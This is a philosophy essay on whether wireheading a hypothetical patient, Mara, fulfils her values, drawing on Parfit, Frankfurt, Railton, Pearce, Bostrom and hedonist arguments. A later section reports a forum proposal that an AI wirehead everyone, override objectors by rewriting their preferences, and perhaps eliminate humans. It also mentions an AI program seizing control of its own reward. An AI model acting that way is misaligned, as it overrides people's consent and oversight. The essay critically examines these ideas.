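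The answer also depends on what kind of preference Mara has now. Bykvist points out that we want some things only on the condition that we will still want them later. If Mara plans to learn Italian next year, she probably wants to do so only if she is still interested by then. But she may want to be honest next year even if she will have stopped caring about honesty. If her concern for her friends is like her plan to learn Italian, it no longer counts once the implant removes it. If it is more like her concern for honesty, the implant leaves it unfulfilled even though she no longer feels it.

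### Creating a desire in order to satisfy it

Someone who sides with the later Mara might point out that the implant constantly satisfies the intense desire she now has for the current. A case from Parfit makes this point look much weaker. He tells you that he will improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but the desire becomes very painful if you have to wait more than an hour. You will never have to, because he will give you all the drug you need.

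Suppose we measure how well your life goes by adding up your satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtracting the unsatisfied ones. If satisfying each morning's desire for the drug counts for 10 and your regret at being an addict counts for 3, you gain 7 a day. Parfit finds it implausible that he has benefited you at all. He gave you a desire and then satisfied it, which left you no better off than if he had done neither.

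Parfit objects to fixing the theory by ignoring desires that people would rather not have. Someone in great pain strongly wants it to stop, and would much rather not have that desire, since without it he wouldn't be in pain. The revised theory would ignore this desire and so imply that the pain isn't bad for him. Parfit prefers to count only desires about one's life as a whole, or about a large part of it. You would prefer not to become an addict, and afterwards you would prefer to be cured, so on this theory the drug doesn't benefit you.

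This solution doesn't settle Mara's case, because before the operation she prefers her ordinary life as a whole, and afterwards she prefers her life with the implant as a whole. The implant also differs from Parfit's drug in being extremely pleasant. His example still suggests that the later Mara's desire for the current adds nothing to the case for the implant, so if the implant is good for her, the pleasure has to be the reason.

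Creating a desire and then satisfying it can benefit someone. Peter Singer has defended a "debit view", on which an unsatisfied preference is like a debt and satisfying it only brings the account back to zero. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that this view is untenable. The view seems to imply that a teacher who gets a child to love music, and then plays her some, has only paid off a debt the teacher created.

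Yu's *Hidden Desires* describes a related problem for desire theorists, whose theory apparently has to treat satisfying an existing desire as no better for you than replacing it with an equally strong one and satisfying that. St. Jules cites Yu for the suggestion that people have hidden desires, including a desire not to have their preferences changed in certain ways. If Mara has such a desire, replacing her desires frustrates it. But a thorough enough implant could replace that desire too.

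### What an informed Mara would want

Dai's suggestion belongs to a long philosophical tradition. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed deciding which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have experienced both. He used this test to argue that the pleasures of the intellect are better than those of the body, and said that if a pig disagreed with Socrates, it was because the pig knew only its own side of the question.

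Wireheads pose a problem for Mill's appeal to competent judges. The later Mara has known both friendship and the current, and she prefers the current. Mill's answer was that people who seem to choose lower pleasures after knowing higher ones have usually lost the capacity for the higher kind, and that a competent judge must still be able to enjoy both. Mara can't enjoy a conversation with a friend while the current is on, so she isn't a competent judge. She might become one if the clinic switched it off and gave her time to recover.

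Peter Railton offered a more careful version of this idea in 1986. He imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A version of him who knew all about his body and situation would want him to drink clear fluids instead. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what this informed self would want the actual Lonnie to want. An informed Mara would therefore advise the ordinary Mara, knowing how each life would feel to her, rather than choose a life for herself.

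In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argues that this approach is unworkable because no single adviser could know what all the lives are like. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* sets out the argument in steps. Reading a description of a life might not tell the adviser how it feels. She could live the lives one after another, but she would remember the earlier ones, and somebody who has already lived fifty lives can't experience Mara's first real friendship as Mara did. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. But she might have judged a life differently while living it, and she would need a way to decide which judgement to trust.

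Wireheading makes this last problem worse. During the blissful life, the adviser would probably have thought nothing else was worth having. Afterwards she would have only a memory of bliss, and if Sotala is right, that memory might hardly move her. Sobel also suggests that an adviser who knew much better lives might think so little of ours that she would wish us dead. Gwern dismisses this as attributing human weaknesses to an ideal judge. Sobel's worry is harder to dismiss here, because the adviser is supposed to be a version of Mara, and someone who had lost such bliss might well think an ordinary life wasn't worth living.

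Connie Rosati and Don Loeb published related criticisms in 1995. Rosati argued that people always see a life from the point of view of someone with a particular character, and that a self who had taken in every point of view might not have a coherent one of her own. Even if she had one, it isn't obvious why Mara should listen to her. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind desire theories is that the standards for judging someone's life must not be alien to her own goals. Loeb's concerns, as Gwern summarises them, were more practical. Learning enough could take lifetimes, and the adviser's verdict might keep changing as she learned more.

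Gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never makes mistakes, and that most of the difficulties disappear if we accept one who sometimes does. To use a commenter's example, nobody needs perfect knowledge to say whether a day spent reading a good book is better than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. A more modest standard for Mara would be what she prefers after a full description of the implant and a short trial, once the current is off and she has been back among her friends for a while.

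David Enoch asks why desire theorists want desires to be informed. We check a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to show a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch displayed, there would be no reason to check. Similarly, if Mara's desires make things valuable to her, there seems to be no reason to correct them first. The ice cream example suggests that we correct them to help her get what she already wants, as when we correct her belief that the red one tastes better. But that reason gives authority to an informed preference only if the preference serves what she already cared about, not if she acquired it because the experience itself changed her.

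In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that both inform people and change them. In her best-known example, you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say it is wonderful and that you can't understand until you try. You can't imagine beforehand what it would be like, and it would change what you care about, so you can't compare the two lives in the usual way. You can't simply trust your friends either, because becoming vampires changed what they care about too. Paul suggests that in such cases people can choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

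This is a serious problem for anyone who refuses the implant because she thinks the bliss would feel hollow, which she can't know. It is less of a problem for Mara, who refuses because she would stop seeing her friends and stop learning things. The clinic has told her that both will happen, so she can know this without knowing how bliss feels.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1971 article on free will that people, unlike other animals, have desires about their desires and care which ones move them to act. *Frankfurt's Theory* explains the distinction with three drug addicts. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes that his craving didn't control him. A "wanton" addict has no view about his craving. A willing addict is glad to have it, and if it started to fade he would do something to bring it back.

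The earlier Mara has a desire of this kind. She wants to be someone who cares about her friends, and she doesn't want a desire for the current to take over. If she woke up with the implant and felt like the unwilling addict, Frankfurt's distinction would help a great deal, because she would reject her own desire to keep it. But she feels no such conflict, because the current at full strength leaves her no attention for what she wants to want. She is more like the wanton, so a judge could consult only the desires about desires that she had before.

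The case is harder if Mara approves of her new desire even when the current is low, as the willing addict would. Scanlon explains that on Frankfurt's account, the willing addict acts freely when he takes the drug but still lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he likes the desire that moves him. The implant would have moved Mara whether or not she approved. That may be a reason to trust her approval less, but many people approve of desires they couldn't have got rid of, such as love for their children.

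Another objection is that desires about desires are only more desires, so it is unclear why they should have special authority. If Mara's wish to care about her friends outranks her desire for the current, a further desire might outrank that wish, and so on without end. Greenspan discusses this regress and Frankfurt's later answer, that it stops when a person is wholehearted and has no remaining conflict that would give her a reason to go further. But the implant could make Mara more wholehearted than she had ever been, and her wholeheartedness would not show how she came to be that way.

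MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* contrasts a desire that a hypnotist implants against your will with one you pay a hypnotist to implant. The change in the brain could be the same in both cases, but it is much easier to think of the desire as your own if you asked for it. So if Mara had gone to the clinic because she wanted to become someone who cared only for bliss, her later contentment would fulfil her earlier wish, but in the case of the muddled records it doesn't.

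### Is becoming a wirehead like dying?

Some people who object to wireheading would say that the later preference isn't Mara's. On their view, someone who cares only about a feeling is no longer the same agent, so the implant ends Mara's life and leaves someone else in her body. When the clinic asked whether to remove the implant, that person had no more right to decide for Mara than a passer-by would.

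The comparison with death is apt in some ways, since Mara's friends would lose her and she would never learn anything again. St. Jules regards killing someone and creating a happier person in his place as a more extreme version of changing his attitudes against his will. But it is hard to believe that the wirehead is literally someone else. In *The Self and the Future* (1970), Bernard Williams asks you to imagine hearing that someone will torture you tomorrow, after you have lost your memories and your character. Most people would still be terrified. Similarly, if a surgeon were going to turn you into an anti-wirehead, you would probably dread the agony as something that would happen to you. It would then be odd to deny that a wirehead's bliss would happen to you too.

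Imagining the implant's removal also helps to distinguish wireheading from death. If the staff took it out after a year and Mara went home, knowing her friends and remembering her old interests, we would say she had been away for a year. It would be strange to say she had died and been brought back. A permanent implant differs only in that nobody takes it out. A defender of the comparison with death could reply that a permanent coma likewise differs from a temporary one only in that the person never wakes, yet many people think it is hardly better than death. But Mara, unlike a person in a coma, feels intense pleasure.

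The objection also affects the fulfilment view. If the wirehead is a stranger, the implant gives Mara nothing, because the pleasure belongs to someone else. If the wirehead is Mara, the pleasure is hers, but so is the wish to keep it, and a judge can't dismiss that wish as someone else's. Survival may also be a matter of degree, as Parfit argued elsewhere. Mara would then partly survive, and both the pleasure and the later preference would partly be hers.

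Comparing wireheading with death probably works better one value at a time. The bliss implant is about as bad as death for Mara's wish to understand the world, but it fulfils her wish to feel pleasure, which death would make impossible. The mood implant hardly resembles death, since she would keep her friends, her interests and her ability to ask whether she liked what she was becoming.

### A test for telling learning from alteration

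Mara's later preference deserves more weight if she has learned something than if the implant has simply altered her. To tell which happened, a judge should ask her, before the operation, to write down what she expects the implant to feel like, what she expects to lose, and what would make her change her mind. Afterwards, the judge can check whether any expectation was wrong and whether correcting it explains her new preference. The man who tried sushi expected it to taste disgusting, and it didn't. Mara correctly expected great pleasure and the loss of her friends, so her new preference can't be explained by correcting a mistake about either.

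The judge should then ask whether the same information would have changed her mind if the implant had not been influencing what she wants. Testing this means turning off the current, waiting for its effects to fade, and letting her spend time with her friends again. If she still prefers the implant and can explain why in terms of things she already cared about, she has probably learned something. If she loses interest in it after a month at home, her preference probably came from the current.

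Whether her approval counts also depends on whether the procedure would have made her approve of whatever it did to her. One bite of sushi doesn't make people like all food, and the man would still have spat out a bad oyster. A surgeon who can make a person cling to agony can make her cling to anything, so her approval would be no evidence that the result was worth having. Mara's refusal to give up the bliss implant should count for nothing if the implant acts on her wants in this way, and for more if it acts only on her pleasure and leaves her free to dislike the result.

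The test gives no clear answer when one experience both teaches people something and changes what they care about. Parenthood teaches people what it is like to love a child and also makes them love one, and they cannot have the knowledge without the love. Gradual change is difficult too. If Mara started with the mood implant and the clinic turned it up slightly each year, she might pass the test every time but have a preference after thirty years that would have failed the test if she had acquired it in a day.

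Mara might also say after a trial that she had expected intense pleasure, but not pleasure this intense. Dai pointed out that knowing wireheading would be the best feeling possible doesn't tell you how good that feeling is. If she had refused because she thought her friendships were worth more than the pleasure, she has learned something relevant, and changing her mind could be reasonable. But the trial may also have weakened her attachment to her friends, and we couldn't tell from her report alone how much each effect contributed to her change of mind.

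Even when a change is clearly an alteration, the earlier preference shouldn't always decide. A woman who has been severely depressed since childhood might refuse deep brain stimulation because she thinks nothing could make her life worth living. If she later has the treatment and is glad of it, she may have changed her mind partly because she had been wrong about what it would do. But the stimulation has also changed what she wants, and she has no healthier earlier self whose values it could be restoring. Most people would still trust her later preference, probably because she can now care about many things she couldn't before, whereas Mara's implant would leave Mara caring about only one.

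## Weighing pleasure against the agent's other values

Suppose the judge relies on what Mara valued before the operation. The bliss implant would satisfy her wish for pleasure but not her concern for her friends or for understanding the world, so whether it fulfils her values overall depends on how much each value counts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, once described human wireheading in much this way. He said that one part of the personality gets what it desires at the expense of another, and that the part that wins tends to want simple pleasure. He thought artificial agents were different, because a program that takes control of its own reward has no losing part. It is doing exactly what it was defined to do, and only its programmers wanted anything else. If he is right about people, it isn't enough to point out that part of Mara gets what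 it wants, since that is true of most bad decisions.

### Putting numbers on Mara's values

Suppose Mara gives pleasure a weight of 0.5, friendship 0.3 and understanding 0.2. The table shows invented scores for how much of each she would have in three possible lives, with 0 meaning none.

| | Pleasure | Friendship | Understanding | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |
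| Bliss implant | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Mood implant | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

We multiply each score by its weight and add the results to get a total. Her ordinary life comes to (0.5 × 5) + (0.3 × 6) + (0.2 × 6) = 5.5. The bliss implant doubles her pleasure but comes to only 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she should refuse it. The mood implant's total is well above both.

Small changes in the numbers would reverse the result against the bliss implant. The implant would beat her ordinary life if its pleasure scored more than 11. Even with a score of 10, it would win if pleasure had a weight above 6/11 (about 0.55) and friendship and understanding shared the rest in the same proportion as before. Hardly anyone could say whether pleasure makes up 50 or 55 per cent of what they care about. The judge also had to pick the score of 10 without knowing how bliss compares with an ordinary good day.

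Some evidence suggests that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) cites a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. It also quotes Bertrand Russell, who said he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy could be worth ten years of life. Forethought suspects that both men were exaggerating. Intensity is also different from value, and Russell's ecstasy came from love rather than direct stimulation. Still, a score above 11 seems possible, so if Mara's values simply add up, a good enough implant will outweigh her friendships.

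### If the values multiply

When we add the scores, we assume that a point of pleasure is worth the same to Mara whether or not she has friends. Her values might multiply instead, so that each is worth more when she has the others. If we use her weights as exponents, her ordinary life scores 5^0.5 × 6^0.3 × 6^0.2, which again comes to about 5.5. The bliss implant scores 10^0.5 × 0^0.3 × 0^0.2, which is zero and would stay zero however much pleasure the implant gave her.

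Yudkowsky similarly thinks that leaving out a single human value could make the whole future worthless. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition, and so replays one perfect experience until the end of time. Another of his imaginary minds wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has. Forethought illustrates the idea with a future whose value is the product of five independent factors, each with a random score between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but the expected value of the future is only about 0.03.

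Multiplication also has odd results. A woman whose depression has taken away all her pleasure would score zero however much she loved her friends, and few people would call her friendships worthless. Multiplication also guarantees that the implant scores below Mara's ordinary life only if the zeros are exact. If the implant left her enough attention to score 0.1 each for friendship and understanding, it would score higher than her ordinary life once its pleasure passed 300.

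A judge could learn something about how Mara's values combine by asking whether she would still want a good meal if she were stranded alone on an island for life. Most people would probably say they would, but that the meal would matter much less with nobody to share it. If Mara agrees, pleasure is worth something to her without friendship, so her values don't simply multiply, but it is worth less than it would be with friendship, so they don't simply add up either.

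### Values that never run out

Wei Dai argued that an agent with values as complex as ours might still choose a very simple future. He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human being and one more, a wish to fill the universe with orgasmium, which is matter arranged to hold as much pleasure as possible. The alien cares about this far more than about any of his other goals. While he has no way to fulfil that wish, he is hard to tell apart from anyone else. But if he gave his values to a superintelligent machine, the machine would fill the universe with orgasmium.

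Dai thought human beings might resemble the alien without knowing it. We have many values, but extra resources don't seem to help us satisfy most of them much further. A person can keep up only so many friendships, and owning a galaxy wouldn't help her keep up many more. If only a few human values can use a galaxy's worth of resources, those few will shape most of the future. Dai did not say that pleasure was one of them, and he was unsure whether the argument described real people. He also pointed out that the argument assumes values add together. If friendship instead multiplies the value of pleasure, a machine that pursued only pleasure would lose nearly everything of value.

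Suppose Mara's friendship and understanding can each score at most 10. If both reached 10 and her pleasure stayed at 5, her life would total 7.5, and a life with the implant would still score higher if its pleasure exceeded 15. If pleasure has no upper limit, enough of it will outweigh her other values, however high their limit is.

But Dai was writing about the resources of whole galaxies, while Mara has only one brain. More resources could create more happy minds, but that helps her only if she values other people's pleasure as well as her own. Her own pleasure may have a limit, as a reader pointed out in the same debate. Understanding might be a better candidate for a value without a limit, since there is nearly always more to learn.

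Each additional point of pleasure might also matter less to Mara the more she already has. Dai thought this quite possible when another reader suggested it about happiness. Suppose that *P* points of pleasure are worth 10*P*/(*P* + 5) to her. Five points are then still worth 5, but no amount is worth as much as 10. The bliss implant's total would stay below 5, and her ordinary life would have the higher total however strong the current was.

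In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), William MacAskill gives a reason to think that repeated bliss has limited value. He asks whether, if you could live for an extraordinarily long time, you would relive the same perfect experience over and over or have a wide variety of wonderful ones. He thinks most of us would choose variety, even if we knew we would never get bored. He concludes that variety may matter across lives too, so that each extra copy of a blissful mind adds less to the value of the world. His example is good evidence that people value variety, but it doesn't show that pleasure itself loses value. The thousandth identical day would feel as good as the first, and a hedonist could say we prefer variety only because repetition has always bored us.

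### Designs that try to keep the other values

The mood implant avoids most of these difficulties because it leaves Mara's friendships and interests unchanged. The philosopher David Pearce has a similar but more ambitious proposal. He wants to abolish suffering and would use genetic engineering to raise our usual level of happiness, to which feedback mechanisms in the brain return us after good or bad news. In *Wirehead Hedonism*, he complains that two images have given lifelong happiness a bad name: the rat at its lever, and soma, the drug that keeps people docile in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

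His website, HedWeb, calls the result "information-sensitive gradients of bliss", meaning that people's well-being would still respond to events but never fall below neutral. For example, if Mara's days now range from −4 to 6, they might then range from 6 to 16. A day when she quarrelled with a friend would still be one of her worst, so she would have a reason to make up. This is only partly wireheading, because engineering would supply the extra ten points but events would still make some days better than others.

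Pearce's plan avoids the self-neglect seen in the rats, and he argues that it needn't make people selfish or passive either. Drugs like MDMA can make people more loving, and dopamine drugs tend to make animals explore more. He is less convincing about boredom. He says we can tire of anything except stimulation of the pleasure centres, which "never palls". But much of the evidence comes from animals that keep working for the current, which may reflect only craving rather than pleasure, and at least one of Olds's rats eventually tired of it.

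The plan also fails to satisfy the desire for fitting emotions. At her father's funeral, Mara would fall from 12 to 7 but still feel good. If she wants to grieve for him, feeling less good than usual would not satisfy that desire.

Someone who values only pleasure might also ask why Pearce stops at gradients. In Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), he accepts that classical utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total happiness, may one day require us to turn the world into "utilitronium", another name for orgasmium. Pearce himself is a negative utilitarian, who gives priority to preventing suffering, and according to HedWeb this view would not oblige anyone to destroy a blissful civilisation to make room for utilitronium. Mara has a simpler reason to prefer gradients, since she values things that utilitronium leaves out.

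Andrés Gómez Emilsson worries more about wireheads getting stuck. In *Wireheading Done Right*, he distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria is energetic and comes from stimulants, exercise or anticipation. Slow euphoria comes from opioids, massage or hugging someone you love, and spiritual euphoria comes from philosophy, meditation or psychedelics. Drugs that produce fast or slow euphoria usually work less well each time and leave the user feeling low. An electrode may avoid both problems, but Gómez Emilsson thinks unlimited fast euphoria would still make people lose interest in their future and in everything except a few rewarding activities.

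His solution is to rewire the brain so that feeling one kind of euphoria makes that kind harder to feel for a while and a different kind easier. His imaginary wireheads, Leona and Link, are full of energy in the morning, creative and mystical in the afternoon, and deeply relaxed at night. They would also need an accurate picture of the world, the ability to escape from mental loops, and knowledge that other people find useful.

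This design answers the objections that wireheads stop learning, neglect themselves and become a burden on everyone else. But Leona's moods depend on the time of day. If she feels inspired every afternoon, she can't use that feeling to judge whether she has had a good idea. Gómez Emilsson also wants wireheads to be useful largely so that they can compete with "pure replicators", beings that work only to survive and multiply and don't care how anyone feels. Being useful would keep Mara in contact with other people as customers, but she wants them as friends.

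Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, considers a world in which machines do everything useful and people can redesign their own minds. Scott Alexander argues in his Astral Codex Ten review, *Book Review*, that safe wireheading limits how bad such a world could be, because people who found nothing else to do could always live in perfect bliss. They could do so without being stupefied, for example by walking through the woods at sunrise while feeling the joy of a first child's birth together with the excitement of a great scientific discovery.

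Some people would still regard this as cheating, so Bostrom suggests other ways to spend their time. They could learn to appreciate art as well as the greatest critics do. They could climb Everest, which would still be an achievement because taking a helicopter doesn't count. If they needed to make a difference to somebody, another person could promise to be sad unless they reached the top, though Alexander finds this idea gimmicky. They could also honour a grandmother who had wanted her descendants to remember her, which no robot could do for them.

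Bostrom's suggestions work well for Mara's friendships. The Independent mentions making a gift by hand for someone you care about, which a machine can't do for Mara. The suggestions work less well for her interest in understanding. In this world, machines have already made the worthwhile discoveries and can put knowledge directly into people's brains. That would satisfy Mara if she only wants to understand things, but not if she wants to discover them herself.

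Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. If a computer could predict from people's genes and training exactly how much they would lift, there would be little point in a weightlifting contest. Bayesian Investor's *deep utopia* (2024) complains, conversely, that Bostrom tries too hard to satisfy the values of people like today's Western academics. Someone who lived for millions of years might feel very differently about having a purpose. Mara's weights might change too, and the judge would then have to decide again which Mara to consult.

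### If nobody needs her work

If Mara had a small child, her duty to the child would give her a strong reason to refuse the bliss implant, even if it fulfilled all her own values. Some people think that such duties are the main objection to wireheading, and that this objection no longer applies once machines can do everything the wirehead used to do. One commenter on LessWrong said they would accept wireheading in such a world. They still disliked the idea, but they disliked a useless ordinary life for much the same reasons, so they would choose the option with more pleasure.

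A second commenter had objected that a wirehead's friends would miss them and that the wirehead would use up resources. Someone asked whether the commenter would change their mind if everyone else were better off. The commenter reluctantly said yes, but only after imagining a world in which their company harmed other people. Otherwise, they couldn't believe that their friends would be happy to lose them.

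Machines could replace Mara's work much more easily than her companionship. If her friends released her from any duty to stay, the objection from duty would no longer apply, but she would still lose friends she values for their own sake.

Still, part of what she values in friendship may be that people need her. Suppose her ordinary life scored 4 for friendship instead of 6 once her friends no longer needed her. That life's total would fall to 4.9, just below the bliss implant's 5. So the claim could be right about some people, especially those who care a great deal about being useful.

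Duties to others can also give people who want to wirehead a reason to wait. In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, Jeff Kaufman imagines wireheading as a kind of retirement for the rich, who save enough to pay others to look after their bodies. He suggests that if it became cheap, a charity that paid for other people to wirehead might increase happiness more cost-effectively than the best charities that reduce suffering. Donors would have to stay unwired to earn the money, so a hedonist who wanted to help others might have to delay wireheading.

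### Wireheading everyone

The LessWrong debate in which Dai and Sotala took part began with a post by a user called denisbider, who thought a friendly AI should wirehead everyone. People find meaning in exploring things, creating things and feeling pleasure, denisbider wrote, but exploring and creating are worthwhile because we enjoy them. A machine that could rewire our brains could therefore give us the enjoyment directly. (This step has the same weakness as the argument from approval.)

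According to denisbider, a utilitarian should then want the AI to use all available resources to create as many beings as possible and keep them in permanent, perfect enjoyment. Direct stimulation would be the most energy-efficient way to do this. Our dislike of the idea made sense when people had to master their surroundings to survive, but the AI would now do that for us. The AI would not accommodate anyone who objected, because giving them a world to live in would use resources that could support more blissful beings. It could instead change their preferences to make them want the bliss.

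One reader pointed out that the argument works only for a utilitarian who values only pleasure, adds it up across everyone, and considers creating a new happy being as good as making an existing one happy. Another noticed that an AI with these aims would have no reason to keep human beings, because it could make simpler creatures that were easier to please and had no brain circuits for unhappiness. A third accepted this and said that we should be eliminated if we are an inefficient way of producing what matters, but a plan with that result is no longer about giving people what they value.

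Changing people's preferences so that they welcome wireheading doesn't strengthen the argument for it. If only pleasure matters, the objectors' preferences never counted, and changing them only spares the objectors some distress. If preferences do matter, replacing the ones people have doesn't satisfy them.

Whether the plan would fulfil people's values depends on the person. It might give someone who cares about little except pleasure almost everything they want. Given Mara's scores in the table, it would be a change for the worse for her, even though she would be delighted afterwards.

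Whether anyone may impose wireheading is a separate question. Suppose the bliss implant's pleasure scored 12, bringing its total to 6, compared with 5.5 for Mara's ordinary life, but she still refused it. The clinic could be right that she had misjudged her own values, but it still shouldn't operate. Most people think adults are entitled to make decisions about their own brains, including bad ones. The clinic could also easily be wrong, since a small change in the weights would reverse the result. And because Mara would approve of the implant afterwards, her reaction would never reveal the mistake.

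Kaufman's dislike of forced wiring led him to ask whether preferences might matter more than happiness, but he found that following them can also be wrong. A small child who badly wants a glowing coal shouldn't have it. If pregnant women in some society drink heavily, the harm to their children matters even though a foetus has no preferences yet. Both cases are good reasons to doubt that current preferences are all that matters, but neither supports overriding Mara's refusal. The child doesn't understand that the coal will burn, and the foetus can't refuse anything, whereas Mara understands what the implant would do and has refused it.

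Kaufman also considers whether the problem would go away if pleasure from a wire were a lesser kind of happiness. He sees no real reason to think it is, and points out that people might also refuse something that would give them true happiness, which would again raise the question of whether to force it on them.

Consent also matters when someone wants the implant. Pearce asks whether we may force people to go on suffering once they have a way to end it. If Mara chose the bliss implant fully understanding what she would lose, she might be mistaken about her own values, but it isn't obvious that anyone should be allowed to stop her.

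The implant's permanence is a problem. Alexander discusses a similar problem with Bostrom's idea of zones where no machine will rescue a climber who falls. He asks whether the machines should save a climber who is dying in a crevasse and shouts that he regrets his choice. Unlike the climber, Mara would have no attention to spare for regret, so her consent would be worth more if the clinic agreed in advance to switch off the current on a fixed date, let her recover, and ask her again.

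## Is pleasure good whatever the agent values?

So far the judge has measured the bliss implant against what Mara cares about. Some defenders of wireheading reject that standard. They think pleasure is objectively good, whatever Mara values, so she is making a mistake if she turns down a lifetime of bliss because she would rather have her friends.

People who argue this way are value realists, who think some things are good whether or not anyone values them. Anti-realists deny this. Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, uses "realist" for anyone who thinks that something other than our value judgements makes those judgements true or false. An anti-realist can still think that Mara is sometimes wrong. On one version of the view, she has reason to do whatever she would judge she had reason to do after adjusting all her judgements until they agreed, a state philosophers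 call reflective equilibrium. She could be far from that state and so be mistaken about the implant, but only by her own standards.

### Would valuing agony make it good?

In the LessWrong debate about wireheading everyone, one reader said that a world full of wireheads was not something they valued, and asked why anyone should create it. Pablo Stafforini objected that this assumed that whatever we value is valuable. He wrote that someone with a differently wired brain might value horrible agony, but that this would be no reason to think agony valuable. In his view, pain is bad because of how it feels, not because of people's attitudes to it.

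His example resembles Sotala's anti-wirehead, but Sotala was asking only what people want, whereas Stafforini's point is that wanting something doesn't make it good.

Another reader answered that what we value is valuable by definition, and asked what evidence there was of any "ought" above our existing goals. A supporter of wireheading asked in return for evidence that our goals matter, as opposed to how our mental states feel from the inside. He also asked whether paperclips would become valuable if someone built a machine that wanted only paperclips, or if such machines outnumbered us. The reply was that paperclips would certainly be valuable to the machine, and that anyone with a more objective way of measuring value was welcome to present it.

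A third reader compared "valuable" to a colour word. Suppose your favourite colour is red, your language has no word for it, and you invent "xylbiz" for red things. You invented the word because you like red, but a thing is xylbiz because of its colour, not because you like it. If your favourite colour changed to purple, tomatoes would still be xylbiz, though you would probably talk about them less.

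This reply deals with Stafforini's example without assuming realism. If "valuable" refers to the kinds of things that we, who hate agony, actually value, then agony isn't valuable, and rewiring somebody's brain won't make it so. If Mara uses the word this way when she says before the operation that her friendships are valuable, the implant can't make her statement false by making her stop caring about them.

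A realist will still be dissatisfied. A society of anti-wireheads could have its own word for what it valued and correctly apply it to agony, but the realist wants to say that these people have missed something about agony itself. Hewitt's dissertation quotes the philosopher R. M. Hare, who doubted that such a claim meant anything: "I do not understand what is meant by 'the objectivity of values'." The demand for evidence is therefore fair, and it applies to the value of pleasure as much as to the value of anything else.

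### Goodness as something we feel

Hewitt, who now writes as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, tries to meet this demand by identifying goodness with something that everybody has felt. Her argument concerns intrinsic goodness, which is the goodness a thing has in itself and not because of what it leads to. A piece of cake is good because people enjoy it, whereas their enjoyment is good in itself. The argument of Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, comes down to this:

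1. All pleasant experiences share a felt quality, and the only accurate way to describe it is to call it good.
2. Having this quality is what it means for something to be intrinsically good.
3. People can observe the quality directly, by noticing how their own experiences feel.
4. So people can observe that pleasure is intrinsically good, and it would be good whatever they thought about it.

Since only experiences feel like anything, it also follows that nothing else is intrinsically good.

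A hot bath and a friend's success don't obviously feel alike in any way. To defend the first premise, Rawlette cites evidence that grief and loneliness share some brain pathways with physical pain, and that people can rate very different pleasures and displeasures on a single scale. The ratings also predict their choices. This evidence is suggestive, but people can also put prices on a haircut and a bicycle, which share no felt quality.

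The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which derives a fact about value from a fact about how pleasure feels. G. E. Moore raised the classic objection to definitions of this kind in 1903. If "good" meant "pleasant", we would expect "Is pleasure good?" to be as trivial as "Is pleasure pleasant?", yet it sounds like a real question. Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses. A pleasure can be good in itself but bad on the whole because of its effects, and people who wonder whether pleasure is good may be wondering whether it is good on the whole. She thinks nobody could sensibly say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way.

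That sentence does sound absurd, but a critic needs to claim only that some pleasures aren't intrinsically good, as many people say of a torturer's enjoyment. Rawlette holds that if the torturer's enjoyment feels as good as the pleasure of nursing an injured bird back to health, it is just as good in itself, though a disposition to enjoy torture is terrible for everyone else. She may be right, but someone who disagrees with her doesn't seem to misunderstand the word "good" the way someone who talks about a married bachelor misunderstands "bachelor".

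Carlsmith argues in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* that even if we can observe directly how pleasure feels, we can't observe that "good" means feeling that way. He imagines a hedonist trying to persuade an ordinary man of this definition by introspection alone. Each time the man asks why he should accept it, the hedonist has to offer to send him a written argument.

### The one moral belief we can trust

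Neil Sinhababu reaches a similar conclusion without defining goodness as pleasure. He begins with how badly people have gone wrong about morality. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus's son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, takes it as one example among many, along with slavery, genocide and the burning of widows. His argument runs roughly as follows:

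1. When people disagree about a basic moral question, at least one side is wrong.
2. People disagree widely about basic moral questions, so a great many moral beliefs are false.
3. When false beliefs about a subject are that common, we should keep only those that come from a reliable process.
4. Looking inward to see what an experience is like is a reliable process, and it tells us that pleasure is good.
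5. No other way of forming moral beliefs is reliable.
6. So we should believe that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from that, and give up the rest of our moral beliefs.

Sinhababu argues that finding false moral beliefs in nearly everyone is evidence that you have some too. Similarly, you probably believe you have an appendix, although you have never seen it, because doctors have found one in other people. The argument doesn't require us to know which side of a disagreement is wrong.

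Sinhababu explains the fourth premise by comparing the goodness of pleasure to the brightness of yellow. If you look at a lemon and attend to your experience of yellow, you can tell that it is bright, and you can tell in the same way that your experience of pleasure is good. People do make mistakes about their experiences, but they also make mistakes about what they see and still trust their eyes. When Sinhababu starts to doubt that pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something tasty and is convinced again.

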